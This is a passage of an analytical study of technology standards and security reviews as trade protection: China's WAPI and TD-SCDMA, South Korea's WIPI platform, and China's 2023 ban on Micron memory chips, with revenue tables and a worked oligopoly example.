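It is less clear what the United States gave in return. Gao reports that it promised to ease export restrictions on some high technology and to support China's bid for "market economy status". Without this status, Chinese goods usually face higher anti-dumping duties, because American officials calculate the duties using costs from other countries. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an official American summary, records much less. The two governments set up a working group to study what China would need to do to qualify, and agreed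 on procedures for American officials to check how Chinese buyers used sensitive technology, which the United States hoped would allow more exports.

A week later, the Commerce Secretary said that China would have to reform its labour standards and currency policy before it could have the status. On the same day, the administration rejected a trade complaint about Chinese labour practices. WTTL (2004), a Washington trade newsletter, said the rejection was in return for China's concessions on WAPI and other matters. But the complaint came from American trade unions, which the newsletter called the White House's main opponents on trade, so the administration may have wanted to reject it anyway.

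Updegrove suspected that the chipmakers mattered more than American diplomacy, which accounts of the episode tend to credit. China imported 85 percent of the semiconductors in its wireless devices, and many of its laptops already contained Intel's Wi-Fi chips. If the chipmakers had carried out their threat, Chinese buyers would have lost their supply within six weeks of the April meeting.

Chinese firms could not have filled the gap. On 5 April the certification centre approved a chip, access points and a laptop from Founder, then China's second-largest computer maker. Two ministry officials told Gao that the access points were incompatible with existing Wi-Fi and too expensive to produce, and so had no market value. Gao found no other firm with certified products. IWNCOMM was about to release WAPI network cards and access points that same week, according to Network Computing's *First Chinese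 WAPI Products Released* (2004), but one supplier's first batch could not have equipped the whole country. The officials' account of Founder's products also helps explain why China gave up the deadline for so little in return.

### Government purchasing and the international ballot

China kept promoting WAPI after suspending the ban. On 30 December 2005, three ministries told government bodies to give priority to home-grown wireless technology. China hadn't joined the WTO's agreement on government purchasing, so it had more freedom to favour domestic suppliers in government purchasing than in the consumer market. According to a Huawei executive whom Gao interviewed, China had also seen a similar policy work when officials, worried about hidden access in Microsoft's software, required government offices to use Chinese versions of the Linux operating system.

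In March 2006 the ministry backed a new WAPI Alliance of 22 Chinese organisations, including telephone companies and manufacturers, to get more products onto the market. China also signalled that it would license foreign companies directly. The main international Wi-Fi companies still stayed away. The cipher was public by then, but 802.11i products were already on sale around the world.

At the same time, China sought recognition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC. If WAPI had become an international standard, other governments would have found it harder to object to it as peculiar to China. China applied in July 2004, but the United States denied visas to three of the five Chinese experts due to discuss WAPI at a meeting in Florida that November. ISO arranged a special meeting in Frankfurt for February 2005,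 but the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds and the Chinese delegation walked out. After another Chinese protest, ISO agreed to consider WAPI alongside 802.11i. Engineers from the two sides met in Beijing in August but failed to combine the standards.

When the ballots closed on 7 March 2006, 8 of the 30 countries voting on WAPI (27 percent) had supported it, while 24 of 31 (77 percent) had supported 802.11i. According to Gao, some ISO members objected that the group behind WAPI had worked in private, that the standard was incompatible with 802.11i, and that without seeing the encryption algorithm they couldn't rule out hidden access to encrypted data. The last objection was partly out of date, since China had published the algorithm in January, while the five-month ballot was still open. Members may not have noticed, or may have had too little time to study it.

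China appealed twice, accusing the IEEE of conspiracy, intimidation and "unethical activities". Some of its complaints were fair. The visa refusals kept its experts away from a meeting where their competitors could speak, and other ISO members remarked on how hard the IEEE lobbied during the ballot. But these complaints don't explain such a wide margin. China got its ballot on equal terms more than a year after the Florida meeting, and by then the IEEE could point to over 200 million devices capable of using 802.11i. Many countries had a practical reason to vote for the standard their equipment already supported, whatever they thought of WAPI's security. The ballot is therefore better evidence that WAPI was commercially weak than that its design was flawed.

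The Chinese delegation walked out again in June 2006, at the Prague meeting that considered the results, although the IEEE repeated its offer to bring the two standards together. China resubmitted WAPI in 2010 and then withdrew it, and ISO cancelled the project in November 2011.

### WAPI in phones

WAPI reached far more users through phones than through government offices. The first iPhones the operator China Unicom sold in 2009 had no Wi-Fi because the telecoms ministry had not been approving phones with it. That year the ministry began to approve Wi-Fi phones if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added WAPI to a version for China in 2010. This requirement was much milder than the 2003 ban because the phones could also use ordinary Wi-Fi networks.

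WAPI still benefited a Chinese company, IWNCOMM, which owned patents on it. In 2017 a Beijing court ordered Sony's phone business to pay IWNCOMM about 9 million yuan for infringing one of those patents. Foreign phone makers thus had to include a technology that most of their customers would seldom use, and could owe its owner money for doing so.

Chinese engineers are still developing WAPI. The Zhongguancun Wireless Network Security Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for WLAN Security, Amendment No. 1* (2025) revises how devices package their authentication messages and names the improved procedure WAI2. Compulsory certification never took effect as planned, and Quality Auditors, a certification consultancy, still cites the 2004 notice that postponed it.

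### Security or techno-nationalism

Chinese officials defended WAPI on security and sovereignty grounds, arguing that Wi-Fi had a serious flaw, that its makers had been slow to repair it, and that a country was entitled to set the rules for its own networks. An expert quoted by edu.cn added that foreign institutions had written 99.8 percent of the world's 16,000 international standards. Other governments also choose the encryption that protects their own offices. The US government, for example, had formal requirements for encryption products, and the Wi-Fi Alliance advertised that 802.11i allowed equipment to meet them. China's 2005 purchasing preference resembled this practice. The 2003 ban went much further, because it covered every café and household.

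American industry groups called the policy techno-nationalism. Gao takes the term from the political scientists Suttmeier and Yao, who used it in 2004 for a state's attempt to use globalisation to benefit its own economy and security. In China's case, this meant using access to its huge market to win acceptance for domestic technology. The motive was economic, since Chinese electronics makers often earned margins of only 2 to 3 percent on products that contained expensive foreign components, while the owners of patents and standards collected royalties. *Standards of Power* (Suttmeier, Yao and Tan, 2006) connects China's interest in standards with its plan to become a world leader in science and technology by 2020.

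Researchers who had developed Chinese technology wanted the government to promote it, but manufacturers often preferred foreign components that already worked. Kennedy (2006), in *The Political Economy of Standards Coalitions*, compares WAPI with a Chinese effort on home networking to explain why China had such trouble turning its standards into commercial products. Salon (2006) quotes Kennedy's description of China's "overwhelming record of failure" up to then. Lenovo's own interests were divided. It had helped to write WAPI and held a licence for it, but as a laptop maker it also needed wireless chips from abroad.

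A wish for political control may also have played some part. Diagrams that Chinese officials showed in early technical talks seemed to include a central system for authenticating wireless users nationwide. Such a system could have helped the state monitor users, but the diagrams are weak evidence that anyone planned this.

The five questions for judging a case give different answers for the ban and for the later purchasing preference:

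| | Ban, 2003–04 | Purchasing preference, from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Same terms for foreign firms? | No. They had to pay a Chinese partner and share technical details | Closer. China signalled that it would license them directly |
| Published test and findings? | In part. WEP's flaw was public, but the cipher was secret | Mostly. The cipher was public from January 2006 |
| Same rule for home products? | Yes. Chinese Wi-Fi equipment had to change too | No. The technology's origin decided who had priority |
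| Less restrictive measure available? | Yes. Open licensing, or a rule for government networks only | Yes. Buyers could have accepted 802.11i as well |
| Who gained, and could home firms supply? | Licensed firms stood to gain but could not supply the market | Members of the WAPI Alliance, in a smaller market |

The ban fits the definition of regulatory protectionism, because the licensing terms burdened foreign firms more than secure encryption required. China published WAPI's secret cipher about two years later and kept promoting it, which suggests that its security had never depended on secrecy. This weakens the best defence of the terms, which is that China could not license the cipher to foreigners without exposing it.

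However, the ban was a badly designed way to protect Chinese firms. The foreign firm in the worked example was only a competitor, but Broadcom and Intel also supplied Chinese computer makers, which would have had fewer laptops to sell if the chip supply had stopped. The firms with the most to gain were those that owned the technology or could charge for access to it, and they needed the foreign chipmakers to keep selling in China and pay them.

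## National standards in mobile phones: TD-SCDMA in China and WIPI in South Korea

Foreign chipmakers could defeat WAPI by threatening to stop deliveries. A government has more control over mobile phone networks, because operators need a licence and radio frequencies from the state. China used this power to bring its own third-generation (3G) standard, TD-SCDMA, to 192 million subscribers by the end of 2013. From 2005 to 2009, South Korea required phones with internet access to carry a Korean software platform, WIPI, and by 2008 more than 40 million phones had it. Because both standards were widely used at home, they are better evidence than WAPI of how this kind of protection affects domestic firms.

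### China's TD-SCDMA

A 3G network carries data fast enough for web pages and video. Most operators outside China chose W-CDMA or CDMA2000, foreign standards that use separate frequencies for uploads and downloads. TD-SCDMA switches rapidly between uploads and downloads on the same frequency. Customers usually download more than they upload, so a TD-SCDMA operator can give downloads more of the time and waste less spectrum.

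TD-SCDMA was only partly Chinese. *Chinese Innovations in Mobile Telecommunications* (Marukawa, 2010) traces it to a company that two Chinese engineers founded in Austin, Texas, in 1995. China's telecoms ministry brought them into a joint venture with its research academy. The German company Siemens joined in 1998, after Europe's standards body had rejected a similar Siemens design. Datang, a state-owned company that grew out of the academy, then led the work.

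One purpose of TD-SCDMA was to rely less on foreign patents with high licence fees, according to *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* (Whalley, Zhou and An, 2009). It is unclear how far it succeeded. By October 2006, companies had filed 148 patents in China on the time-switching method and 66 on another part of the design. Datang, Huawei and ZTE held about 30 percent of the first group and about half of the second, while Siemens held over a fifth of each. But *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy* (Yan and Li, 2018) puts the Chinese companies' share at only about 7 percent.

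Unlike WAPI, TD-SCDMA never became a compulsory national standard. *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014) describes how the ministry protected it with money, spectrum and licences. The ministry gave manufacturers 700 million yuan, which they paid to Datang as licence fees. In 2002 it set aside 155 megahertz of spectrum for TD-SCDMA and left 180 megahertz for the two foreign standards to share. It also refused to license any 3G service until TD-SCDMA was ready.

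China's refusal to issue any 3G licences was probably the most valuable protection. W-CDMA services had started in Japan in 2001. If Chinese operators had bought the same technology, they would have had equipment, phones and customers in place before TD-SCDMA worked, and little reason to change. Withholding every licence kept the market open for the home standard while formally treating all three standards alike. This formal equality was convenient because, according to USTR, China had promised the United States "technology neutrality" in 3G licensing in April 2004, in the same talks that ended the WAPI ban. By February 2007 the repeated delays had led observers to suspect that TD-SCDMA was not good enough yet, Taipei Times (2007) reported.

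The government finally issued the licences in January 2009. It assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, W-CDMA to China Unicom and CDMA2000 to China Telecom. China Mobile had wanted W-CDMA, which had much in common with its existing second-generation (2G) network, but the ministry refused. China Mobile had begun a commercial trial of TD-SCDMA in April 2008, a year before China Telecom's service opened and 18 months before China Unicom's.

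The government had two reasons to give TD-SCDMA, the least proven standard, to China Mobile, the largest operator. It wanted to create demand for Datang and other equipment makers, and, according to GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, it wanted to reduce China Mobile's dominance. The state owned all three operators, so it wasn't favouring a state-owned operator over a private one.

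China Mobile had over 70 percent of China's 2G subscribers, but its share of the 3G market stayed below half for the first five years. The table shows Marukawa's figures for 3G subscribers, in millions, and China Mobile's share calculated from them.

| End of year | China Mobile (TD-SCDMA) | China Unicom (W-CDMA) | China Telecom (CDMA2000) | China Mobile's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 33% |
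| 2010 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 44% |
| 2011 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 36.3 | 40% |
| 2012 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 38% |
| 2013 | 191.6 | 122.6 | 103.1 | 46% |

At the end of 2012, only 12 percent of China Mobile's customers used 3G, compared with 32 percent of China Unicom's and 43 percent of China Telecom's. One reason was a shortage of TD-SCDMA phones. In June 2010 China Mobile offered 28 models, while China Unicom, which could choose from phones that manufacturers already made for the rest of the world, offered 94. The early TD-SCDMA figures also make the standard look more successful than it was, because they include home telephones that China Mobile gave away to customers who paid 120 yuan of call charges in advance. The government was planning other rules to restrain China Mobile at the time, so the standard may not explain the whole gap.

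Nomura Securities estimated that China Mobile's TD-SCDMA network was likely to cost more than 188 billion yuan by the end of 2014, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). Phones and marketing brought the total to about 200 billion yuan, or $32 billion. By then China Mobile had decided to stop expanding the network and concentrate on 4G. An industry insider told Kinney, in *RIP*, that TD-SCDMA was dead.

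China Mobile would also have spent a great deal on a W-CDMA network, so the real cost of TD-SCDMA is the difference between that amount and the $32 billion, plus whatever Chinese customers lost by waiting up to eight years for 3G. Nobody seems to have estimated either part of that cost.

### Did TD-SCDMA prepare China for 4G?

Duncan Clark, the chairman of a telecoms consultancy in Beijing, told Knowledge at Wharton that the Chinese were "now realizing the cost of that mistake". But Yan and Li, who interviewed officials, academics and industry professionals, consider TD-SCDMA a success. They emphasise that it led to TD-LTE, a 4G standard that also switches between uploads and downloads on one frequency. In November 2007, 27 companies agreed on a version of TD-LTE that divided time in a way based on TD-SCDMA. Many 5G networks work on the same principle, so Yan and Li's argument can be extended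 to them.

TD-SCDMA found hardly any customers abroad, but by October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted TD-LTE. This was still far fewer than the main form of LTE, which had 260 operators in 95 countries by the end of that year. *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) takes a position between the two camps. It treats the 3G standard as a failure, partly because the suppliers coordinated badly, but China Mobile's work on 4G as a successful attempt to catch up.

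It is harder to show that Chinese manufacturers needed TD-SCDMA. Huawei applied for more patents than any other company in the world in 2008, before China had issued any 3G licences. It was already selling network equipment for other standards to foreign operators, so it must have learnt much of its trade outside the protected market. TD-SCDMA may have given Huawei useful experience for 4G, but the company would probably have been a strong competitor anyway.

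In 2014 Marukawa doubted that the 4G standard would help Chinese firms much either. Owning a standard is most valuable when customers cannot easily switch to another, but chips had improved enough for one phone to use several standards, and China Mobile's 4G phones worked with five. An owner who charged high patent fees would therefore drive customers to other standards, and a government that favoured its own standard would do little to help domestic firms or harm foreign ones.

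The licence delay did accidentally help some Chinese companies that the government had been trying to suppress. Around Shenzhen, hundreds of small firms assembled cheap 2G phones from ready-made chips and circuit boards, often illegally. They sold about 70 million phones in China in 2008. Marukawa argues that they had time to master the old technology because the government delayed the new one. Established brands adopted some of their ideas, such as phones with two SIM cards for people who travelled between cities.

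### South Korea's WIPI

WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, was software that let a phone download and run applications such as games. Korea's mobile operators had each used a different platform, so developers had to write several versions of the same application. The government wanted one platform that would work on every network, and in 2001 it brought Samsung, LG, the operators and state research institutes together to develop it. The aim was sensible because a common platform could have saved Korean developers a lot of money.

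The South Korean government originally planned to make WIPI the only platform for downloading content. That would have shut out the American chip company Qualcomm's platform, BREW, which had over seven million Korean users. The United States objected, and in April 2004 the two governments reached a compromise that let Korea require WIPI but allowed operators to add other platforms, as Converge Digest reported. The rule took effect in April 2005, and two years later Qualcomm (2007) announced the first Korean phones with both platforms.

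Lee and Oh compare this outcome with WAPI's in *The political economy of standards setting by newcomers*. They attribute WIPI's adoption partly to a more open standard and process, and to the government's willingness to compromise. That willingness also undermined the original goal, because a developer could no longer assume that everyone would write for WIPI alone.

The compromise protected Qualcomm but did little for foreign phone makers. Korean phones had to comply with the same rule, but Samsung and LG could spread the cost over most of the Korean market. Kim (2008) explains in *Wireless Operators in Talks With Nokia, Apple Over Phones* that a foreign company had to develop a special version for a country with 2 percent of the world's phone sales. Most foreign companies stayed away, as Fischer and Serra's model would predict when a second version costs too much. The Taiwanese company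 HTC agreed to install WIPI on a smartphone in 2008, and the regulator let BlackBerry sell phones without it to business customers.

Korean manufacturers had almost 90 percent of the market when the government decided to end the WIPI requirement, but the requirement cannot explain all of that share. Well before WIPI became compulsory, Nokia had left Korea because of weak sales, two years after entering in 2001, according to The Financial Express' *Korea signals lifting of handset barrier*. Korea's 2G networks also used a different technology from most of the world's, which had already made foreign phones expensive to adapt.

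The operators gained too, since they controlled which applications their customers could buy and charged heavily for data. Customers were afraid of the bill, so the market for applications that WIPI was supposed to create stayed small. *The study on the Smartphone strategies of Samsung and LG* (Kim, 2010) reports that mobile data's share of operators' revenue in South Korea was less than half that in the United States or China, and about a quarter of that in Japan. Data revenue at SK Telecom, the biggest operator, fell from 1.2 trillion won in 2006 to 1 trillion in 2008.

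### How much did WIPI delay the iPhone?

Apple's iPhone went on sale in the United States in June 2007 and in Korea in November 2009. The WIPI requirement can explain at most about nine months of that delay. The original iPhone could not have connected to any Korean network. The 3G version, which could, came out in July 2008, and WIPI remained compulsory until April 2009.

Other obstacles explain the rest of the delay, and they might have held up the iPhone even without WIPI. Kim's thesis describes operators who wanted to keep control of mobile data and disliked Apple's terms, which included a larger subsidy for each phone than Samsung or LG received. One operator, KT, asked Apple to remove the phone's Wi-Fi. Apple also needed a licence to handle users' location data. In September 2009 the regulator offered to waive this requirement if the operators controlled the location service. Apple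 refused, applied for its own licence, and received it on 18 November.

On 10 December 2008, the regulator decided to drop WIPI. It wanted more choice for consumers, more competition and cheaper phones, according to Campaign Asia's *Korea set to open door to foreign mobile manufacturers*. Manufacturers elsewhere were also moving to smartphone operating systems that supported their own applications, which made a compulsory Korean platform look increasingly pointless.

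When the iPhone arrived, smartphones' share of the Korean phone market rose from 3 to 10 percent within a week. Samsung recovered with the Galaxy S in 2010, but LG did not. By 2020 Samsung had 65 percent of the Korean smartphone market, Apple 20 percent and LG 13 percent, according to figures in Asia Economy, and in April 2021 LG announced it was leaving the business.

Samsung and LG had the same protection under WIPI, so it cannot explain why they fared so differently. Kim's thesis attributes the difference to their strategies. Both had been slow to take smartphones seriously, but Samsung then set out to compete in software as well as hardware, while LG concentrated on hardware. Asia Economy's *8 Years of the Mobile Device Distribution Act* suggests that a later Korean law on phone subsidies may also have hurt LG.

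### Time to learn or time lost

WIPI is unlikely to explain the rise of Korea's phone makers, because Samsung and LG were already the world's third- and fourth-largest in 2004, the year before the rule took effect. International Business Times wrote in 2009 that regulation of the home market was the reason they had become second and third. That claim is more plausible for a rule from the 1990s that permitted only CDMA, a 2G technology that Korea had helped Qualcomm develop.

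Japan also chose a national 2G standard, PDC, but its phone makers fared much worse than Korea's. Three of the world's five largest phone makers were Japanese in 1990, but by 2004 the largest Japanese maker had 2.3 percent of the world market. No foreign operator had adopted PDC, whereas CDMA had 114 million subscribers by the end of 2002, many of them outside Korea. Korean manufacturers could therefore sell abroad what they had learnt to make at home, while Japanese manufacturers had to start again with a foreign standard, pay licence fees of 6 to 10 percent of a phone's price, and compete with the companies that had designed it.

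This comparison suggests that the time to learn that a protected standard gives firms is valuable only if their new skills are useful outside the protected market. WIPI resembles PDC because experience with WIPI was of little use to developers who wanted to sell iPhone applications. TD-SCDMA lies in between, because it had almost no market abroad but some of its engineering survived in a 4G standard that was used in other countries.

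International approval doesn't guarantee such a market. In *WIPI, WiBro, DMB... Galapagos Technologies Lagging Behind in Standards Competition*, Lim discusses WiBro, a Korean mobile internet system that the IEEE approved in 2005. It attracted only 500,000 subscribers in Korea in five years, and the government gave up on it in 2013 after LTE overtook it.

Higher sales at home are also poor evidence of learning. In 1999 China began to license phone manufacturers, barred new foreign ones and required foreign manufacturers already in the country to export most of their output. Chinese brands' share of the home market rose from nothing in 1998 to 55 percent in 2003, but soon fell below half. They lacked important technology of their own, and Nokia could make phones more cheaply because it made so many more of them.

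A few cases cannot settle the question because the countries and companies differed in many other ways. Ernst, Lee and Kwak (2014) describe the public policy of standard setting as "grossly under-researched" even in Western economies, and there seems to be no study that isolates the effect of TD-SCDMA or WIPI on home firms. Without WIPI, Samsung might have faced the iPhone at home a few months earlier and responded sooner, or it might just have lost more customers. If China had issued 3G licences in 2002, Huawei and ZTE could have gained experience with W-CDMA at home years earlier, but they might also have lost those first contracts to Ericsson and Nokia.

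## China's cybersecurity review and the Micron ban

The phone standards in China and South Korea applied to a whole class of products, and any manufacturer could in principle comply. A security review lets a government exclude a single supplier without naming a requirement it failed to meet. On 31 March 2023, China opened a review of Micron, one of the world's three big makers of computer memory. On 21 May it told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Two state-backed Chinese competitors, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), stood to gain, but so did Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, which complicates the case that China was protecting its own firms.

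### How a review works

China's cybersecurity reviews are governed by the *Cybersecurity Review Measures* (2021) of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that ruled against Micron. The CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office runs the reviews.

The buyer normally starts the review. Before an infrastructure operator buys a network product, it must judge whether the product could affect national security. If so, the operator applies for a review and submits a risk analysis and the draft contract. It must also get the supplier to promise not to steal data, take control of equipment, or cut off supplies "without justifiable reasons". An American chipmaker could not keep the last promise if the US government banned its exports, and the Measures don't specify whether such a ban would be a justifiable reason.

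An online platform with personal information on more than a million users must apply for a cybersecurity review before it lists its shares abroad. Any agency that takes part in the reviews can also propose one if it thinks a product may affect national security. The Cybersecurity Review Office then needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a high-level Communist Party body, so politicians agree to the review before anyone has examined the product.

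Article 16 of the Measures lets regulators start a review themselves, although DigiChina saw no explicit sign of this power in the Measures when the Micron review opened. The American law firm WilmerHale noted the power in *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* and thought the CAC had probably used it against Micron, since the announcement mentioned no application from a buyer.

A review that begins with an application has up to four stages:

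1. The office has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary.
2. It then has 30 working days, or 45 in a complicated case, to draft a conclusion and send it to the other agencies.
3. The agencies have 15 working days to reply. If they all agree, the office informs the operator and the review ends.
4. If they disagree, the office consults more widely, drafts a new conclusion and submits it to the Party commission. This special procedure generally takes up to 90 working days, but the office can extend it, and the Measures set no maximum.

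Time the office spends waiting for extra documents doesn't count toward the review deadline. The buyer must take steps to reduce the risk during the review, so a supplier can lose orders before the review ends. The Micron review took about 33 working days, which suggests that the agencies agreed and didn't need the special procedure for disagreements.

The Measures do not give companies a right of appeal, though they can complain about a reviewer. China's Data Security Law, one of the laws on which the Measures are based, makes decisions in data security reviews under that law final. The notice on Micron cited two other laws, so it is unclear whether the company could have challenged the decision in a Chinese court.

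The procedure does not formally single out foreign companies. Ross and Zhou (2021) made this point about the previous version of the rules in *China issues new cybersecurity review measures*, though they expected a significant effect on foreign suppliers. The earlier reviews that China made public all concerned Chinese companies, but they were about the companies' handling of data. They covered the ride-hailing company DiDi, two truck-hailing services, a recruitment app and an academic database. WilmerHale believed that Micron's review was the first the CAC had started on its own initiative against a foreign company.

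### The decision against Micron

The CAC opened the review with a notice a few lines long, saying that it aimed to secure the infrastructure supply chain and guard against hidden problems in Micron's products. In May, it concluded that the products had relatively serious security problems and posed a major risk to the supply chain, but it didn't describe any of the problems. The US Commerce Department rejected the claims, and neither government released evidence that an outsider could check.

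Before the Micron review concluded, DigiChina had wondered whether China would keep judging each use of a product separately or would use the review system to ban a supplier from critical infrastructure altogether. The decision barred critical infrastructure operators from buying any Micron product, whether for a power station's control room or an office computer. Other Chinese customers, such as phone makers, could continue to buy. But because it is hard to tell what counts as critical infrastructure, companies that might be covered had good reason to avoid Micron too.

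Many people doubted that a memory chip could endanger a network. Micron's two main products are DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on until the power goes off, and NAND flash, which stores data permanently, for example in solid-state drives. A DRAM chip doesn't run programs or connect to a network by itself, so it would be a poor tool for spying, but it can still have security flaws. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a DRAM chip could change the data in neighbouring rows, which attackers later used to take control of computers. But the researchers found the flaw in chips from all three manufacturers they tested.

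A drive is a more realistic danger because it contains a small processor with its own software. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a hacking group, widely believed to be American, that could rewrite this software so that its spyware survived when the owner erased the drive. The group could infect drives from Micron, Samsung, Toshiba and most other makers. China therefore had a real reason to inspect foreign drives carefully, but that doesn't explain why it banned only Micron or why the ban included DRAM.

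### What the ban cost Micron

The table shows Micron's revenue, in billions of dollars, by where customers have their headquarters. The figures come from Micron's annual report for fiscal 2025, except those for fiscal 2026, which come from *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue* (Duprey, 2026). Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September, so the ban affected only about the last three months of fiscal 2023.

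| Fiscal year | Mainland China | Hong Kong | All customers | Mainland share | Share with Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.18 | 0.34 | 15.54 | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 3.05 | 1.07 | 25.11 | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| 2025 | 2.64 | 1.14 | 37.38 | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 2026 | 8.34 | 6.29 | 133.19 | 6.3% | 11.0% |

In the first full year after the ban, Micron's revenue from mainland customers rose by 40 percent because memory prices were recovering from a slump. Its revenue elsewhere grew faster, so the mainland's share of the total fell.

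The larger fall in share came in fiscal 2025, mainly because revenue grew elsewhere. Micron's total revenue rose by $12.3 billion that year. Of this, $9.7 billion came from the business unit that serves the largest cloud companies and sells high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that feed data to AI processors. American export controls restricted HBM sales to China from December 2024, so Chinese customers could not have contributed much to that growth even without China's ban.

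The ban probably cost Micron sales of ordinary server memory. Revenue from mainland customers fell by 13 percent in fiscal 2025. Worldwide, Micron's revenue from memory for phones, personal computers and cars was almost flat, while revenue in its unit serving smaller cloud companies and other data centres rose by 45 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if Micron kept its Chinese phone and car customers but missed the growth in Chinese data centres.

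eSecurity Planet's *China Opens Cybersecurity Review of Palo Alto Networks Products* (2026) repeats The Register's claim that leaving the Chinese server market cost Micron billions a year. That claim looks possible, if somewhat high. If Micron's revenue from mainland and Hong Kong customers had grown as fast as the rest of its revenue in fiscal 2025, it would have reached $6.6 billion instead of $3.8 billion. The $2.8 billion difference overstates the ban's effect that year because it includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Micron could not have sold in China.

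Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had not recovered from the ban. The company would keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers, and to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them Lenovo. The ban applied only to operators of critical infrastructure, so Micron's withdrawal went further than it required. Private data centre operators that hope to serve banks or ministries may also avoid Micron's chips.

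The $14.6 billion that Duprey reported in November 2026 is almost four times the previous year's figure, which seems hard to reconcile with this retreat. It is the sum of the mainland and Hong Kong figures for fiscal 2026, on the same basis as the earlier years. A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters are in China, wherever Micron ships the chips. The total therefore includes memory for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia but excludes memory for an American company's laptop assembled in China.

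The increase also came mostly from higher prices. In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, Micron's revenue was almost five times as high as a year earlier, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 45.7 to 87 percent. Those figures imply that production costs rose only about 15 percent, so Micron was not selling many more chips. Chinese customers' share of revenue stayed close to the previous year's, but managers expect it to fall below 10 percent in fiscal 2027.

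Another company figure looks inconsistent with the table. In June 2023 Micron said that customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of that revenue was at risk. This estimate included chips that Chinese companies bought through distributors. The table presumably counts some of those sales under the distributor's location, such as Taiwan, so it may understate both Micron's Chinese business and its losses.

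The ban has not driven Micron out of China. The value of its factories, equipment and leases there rose from $486 million to $544 million in fiscal 2025. But in its March 2026 quarterly report, Micron (2026) still listed the ban as a drag on its revenue and ability to compete.

### Was it security?

There is little evidence that Micron's chips had a hidden flaw. A government that had found a dangerous flaw would normally want the manufacturer to repair it or operators to remove the affected chips. China told operators to stop buying Micron's chips, which does nothing about those already in their computers. The CAC may have given private instructions about the installed chips, but there is no public sign that it did.

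The supply interruption that Hong Yanqing wrote about is a more convincing concern. A ban on new purchases makes more sense as a response to this risk than to a hidden flaw, because it makes operators find other suppliers while their existing chips still work.

Still, a complete ban was a strange remedy. The Measures require reviewers to consider the diversity of a product's sources, and the ban removed one of the three large suppliers of DRAM. China could instead have limited Micron's share of each operator's purchases or required operators to keep a stock of spare chips. The other two large suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, used American equipment, and their factories in China needed American permission to import it. They were safer than Micron, but operators could not rely on them if Washington decided to cut off China's supply of memory chips altogether.

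### Was it retaliation?

Retaliation explains the timing better. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted exports of chipmaking technology to China, and in December it put YMTC on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence. Japan announced its own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in the week the Micron review began. China announced the result on the last day of a summit at which leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had just criticised economic coercion. These dates alone are weak evidence, because disputes over chips arose in almost every month of 2023.

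Micron was also a convenient target. WilmerHale noted that China depended relatively little on the company, and less on imported memory than on other imported chips. It correctly expected China to be more careful with American chipmakers that were harder to replace. An oversupply of memory made retaliation even less disruptive for China, since Chinese buyers could easily find other suppliers. In fiscal 2023, the oversupply led Micron to write down its unsold stock by $1.8 billion.

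Chinese media also accused Micron of lobbying for American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers and profiting from them. DigiChina reported the accusation without trying to verify it, but thought Micron's reputation as unfriendly to China was important for understanding the review. If officials believed the accusation, the ban may have been meant to punish Micron as well as to send a message to Washington.

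The ban on Micron was still in force in March 2026, during a trade truce between China and the United States. That is only weak evidence against retaliation as the original motive, because the American restrictions that probably provoked the ban were also still largely in place.

### Was it protection?

The Chinese state had a financial interest in Micron's competitors CXMT and YMTC. Micron's annual report describes both as state-owned or state-affiliated. Micron has a reason to describe them this way, but their funding supports the description. CXMT, which makes DRAM, started in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei, and a national chip investment fund owned almost 9 percent of the company before CXMT listed its shares. YMTC makes NAND flash in Wuhan. The same national fund invested about 12.9 billion yuan in YMTC in early 2023, shortly before the Micron review. The investment may have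 been a response to YMTC's loss of American equipment, so it doesn't show that officials were already planning the ban.

Neither CXMT nor YMTC could take much of Micron's server business at first. CXMT mainly made older kinds of DRAM in 2023, and didn't start selling DDR5, the type that new servers use, until about the end of 2024. YMTC's technology was closer to the best, but American sanctions made it hard to expand production. Samsung and SK Hynix were the obvious replacements. According to the Financial Times, the US government asked South Korea in April 2023 to discourage those two companies from filling the gap if China banned Micron.

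Adding two more foreign firms to the earlier worked example shows why this weakens the protection argument. Suppose three foreign firms can make a unit for $30 and the home firm for $40, and the price is again 100 minus total output. Each foreign firm sells 16 units, the home firm sells 6, and the price is $46.

Suppose the government bans one of the foreign firms. The other two each increase their output to 20 units, the home firm increases its output to 10, and the price rises to $50. Of the 16 units that the banned firm used to sell, the home firm gains 4, the remaining foreign firms gain 8, and buyers go without the other 4. The home firm's profit rises from $36 to $100, but consumers lose $208. A regulator with no other motive would adopt this ban only if it valued a dollar of home profit at more than $3.25 of consumer surplus. When there was just one foreign firm to ban, valuing it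 at $0.80 was enough.

CXMT would have gained even less than the example's home firm, since it couldn't yet make the newest server memory. If officials wanted to increase its sales in 2023, banning one American firm while leaving the market open to two South Korean ones was an expensive way to do it. But the example leaves out what a home firm might learn from a protected market. Officials planning ten years ahead might have accepted a loss for consumers to get Chinese data centres used to changing suppliers.

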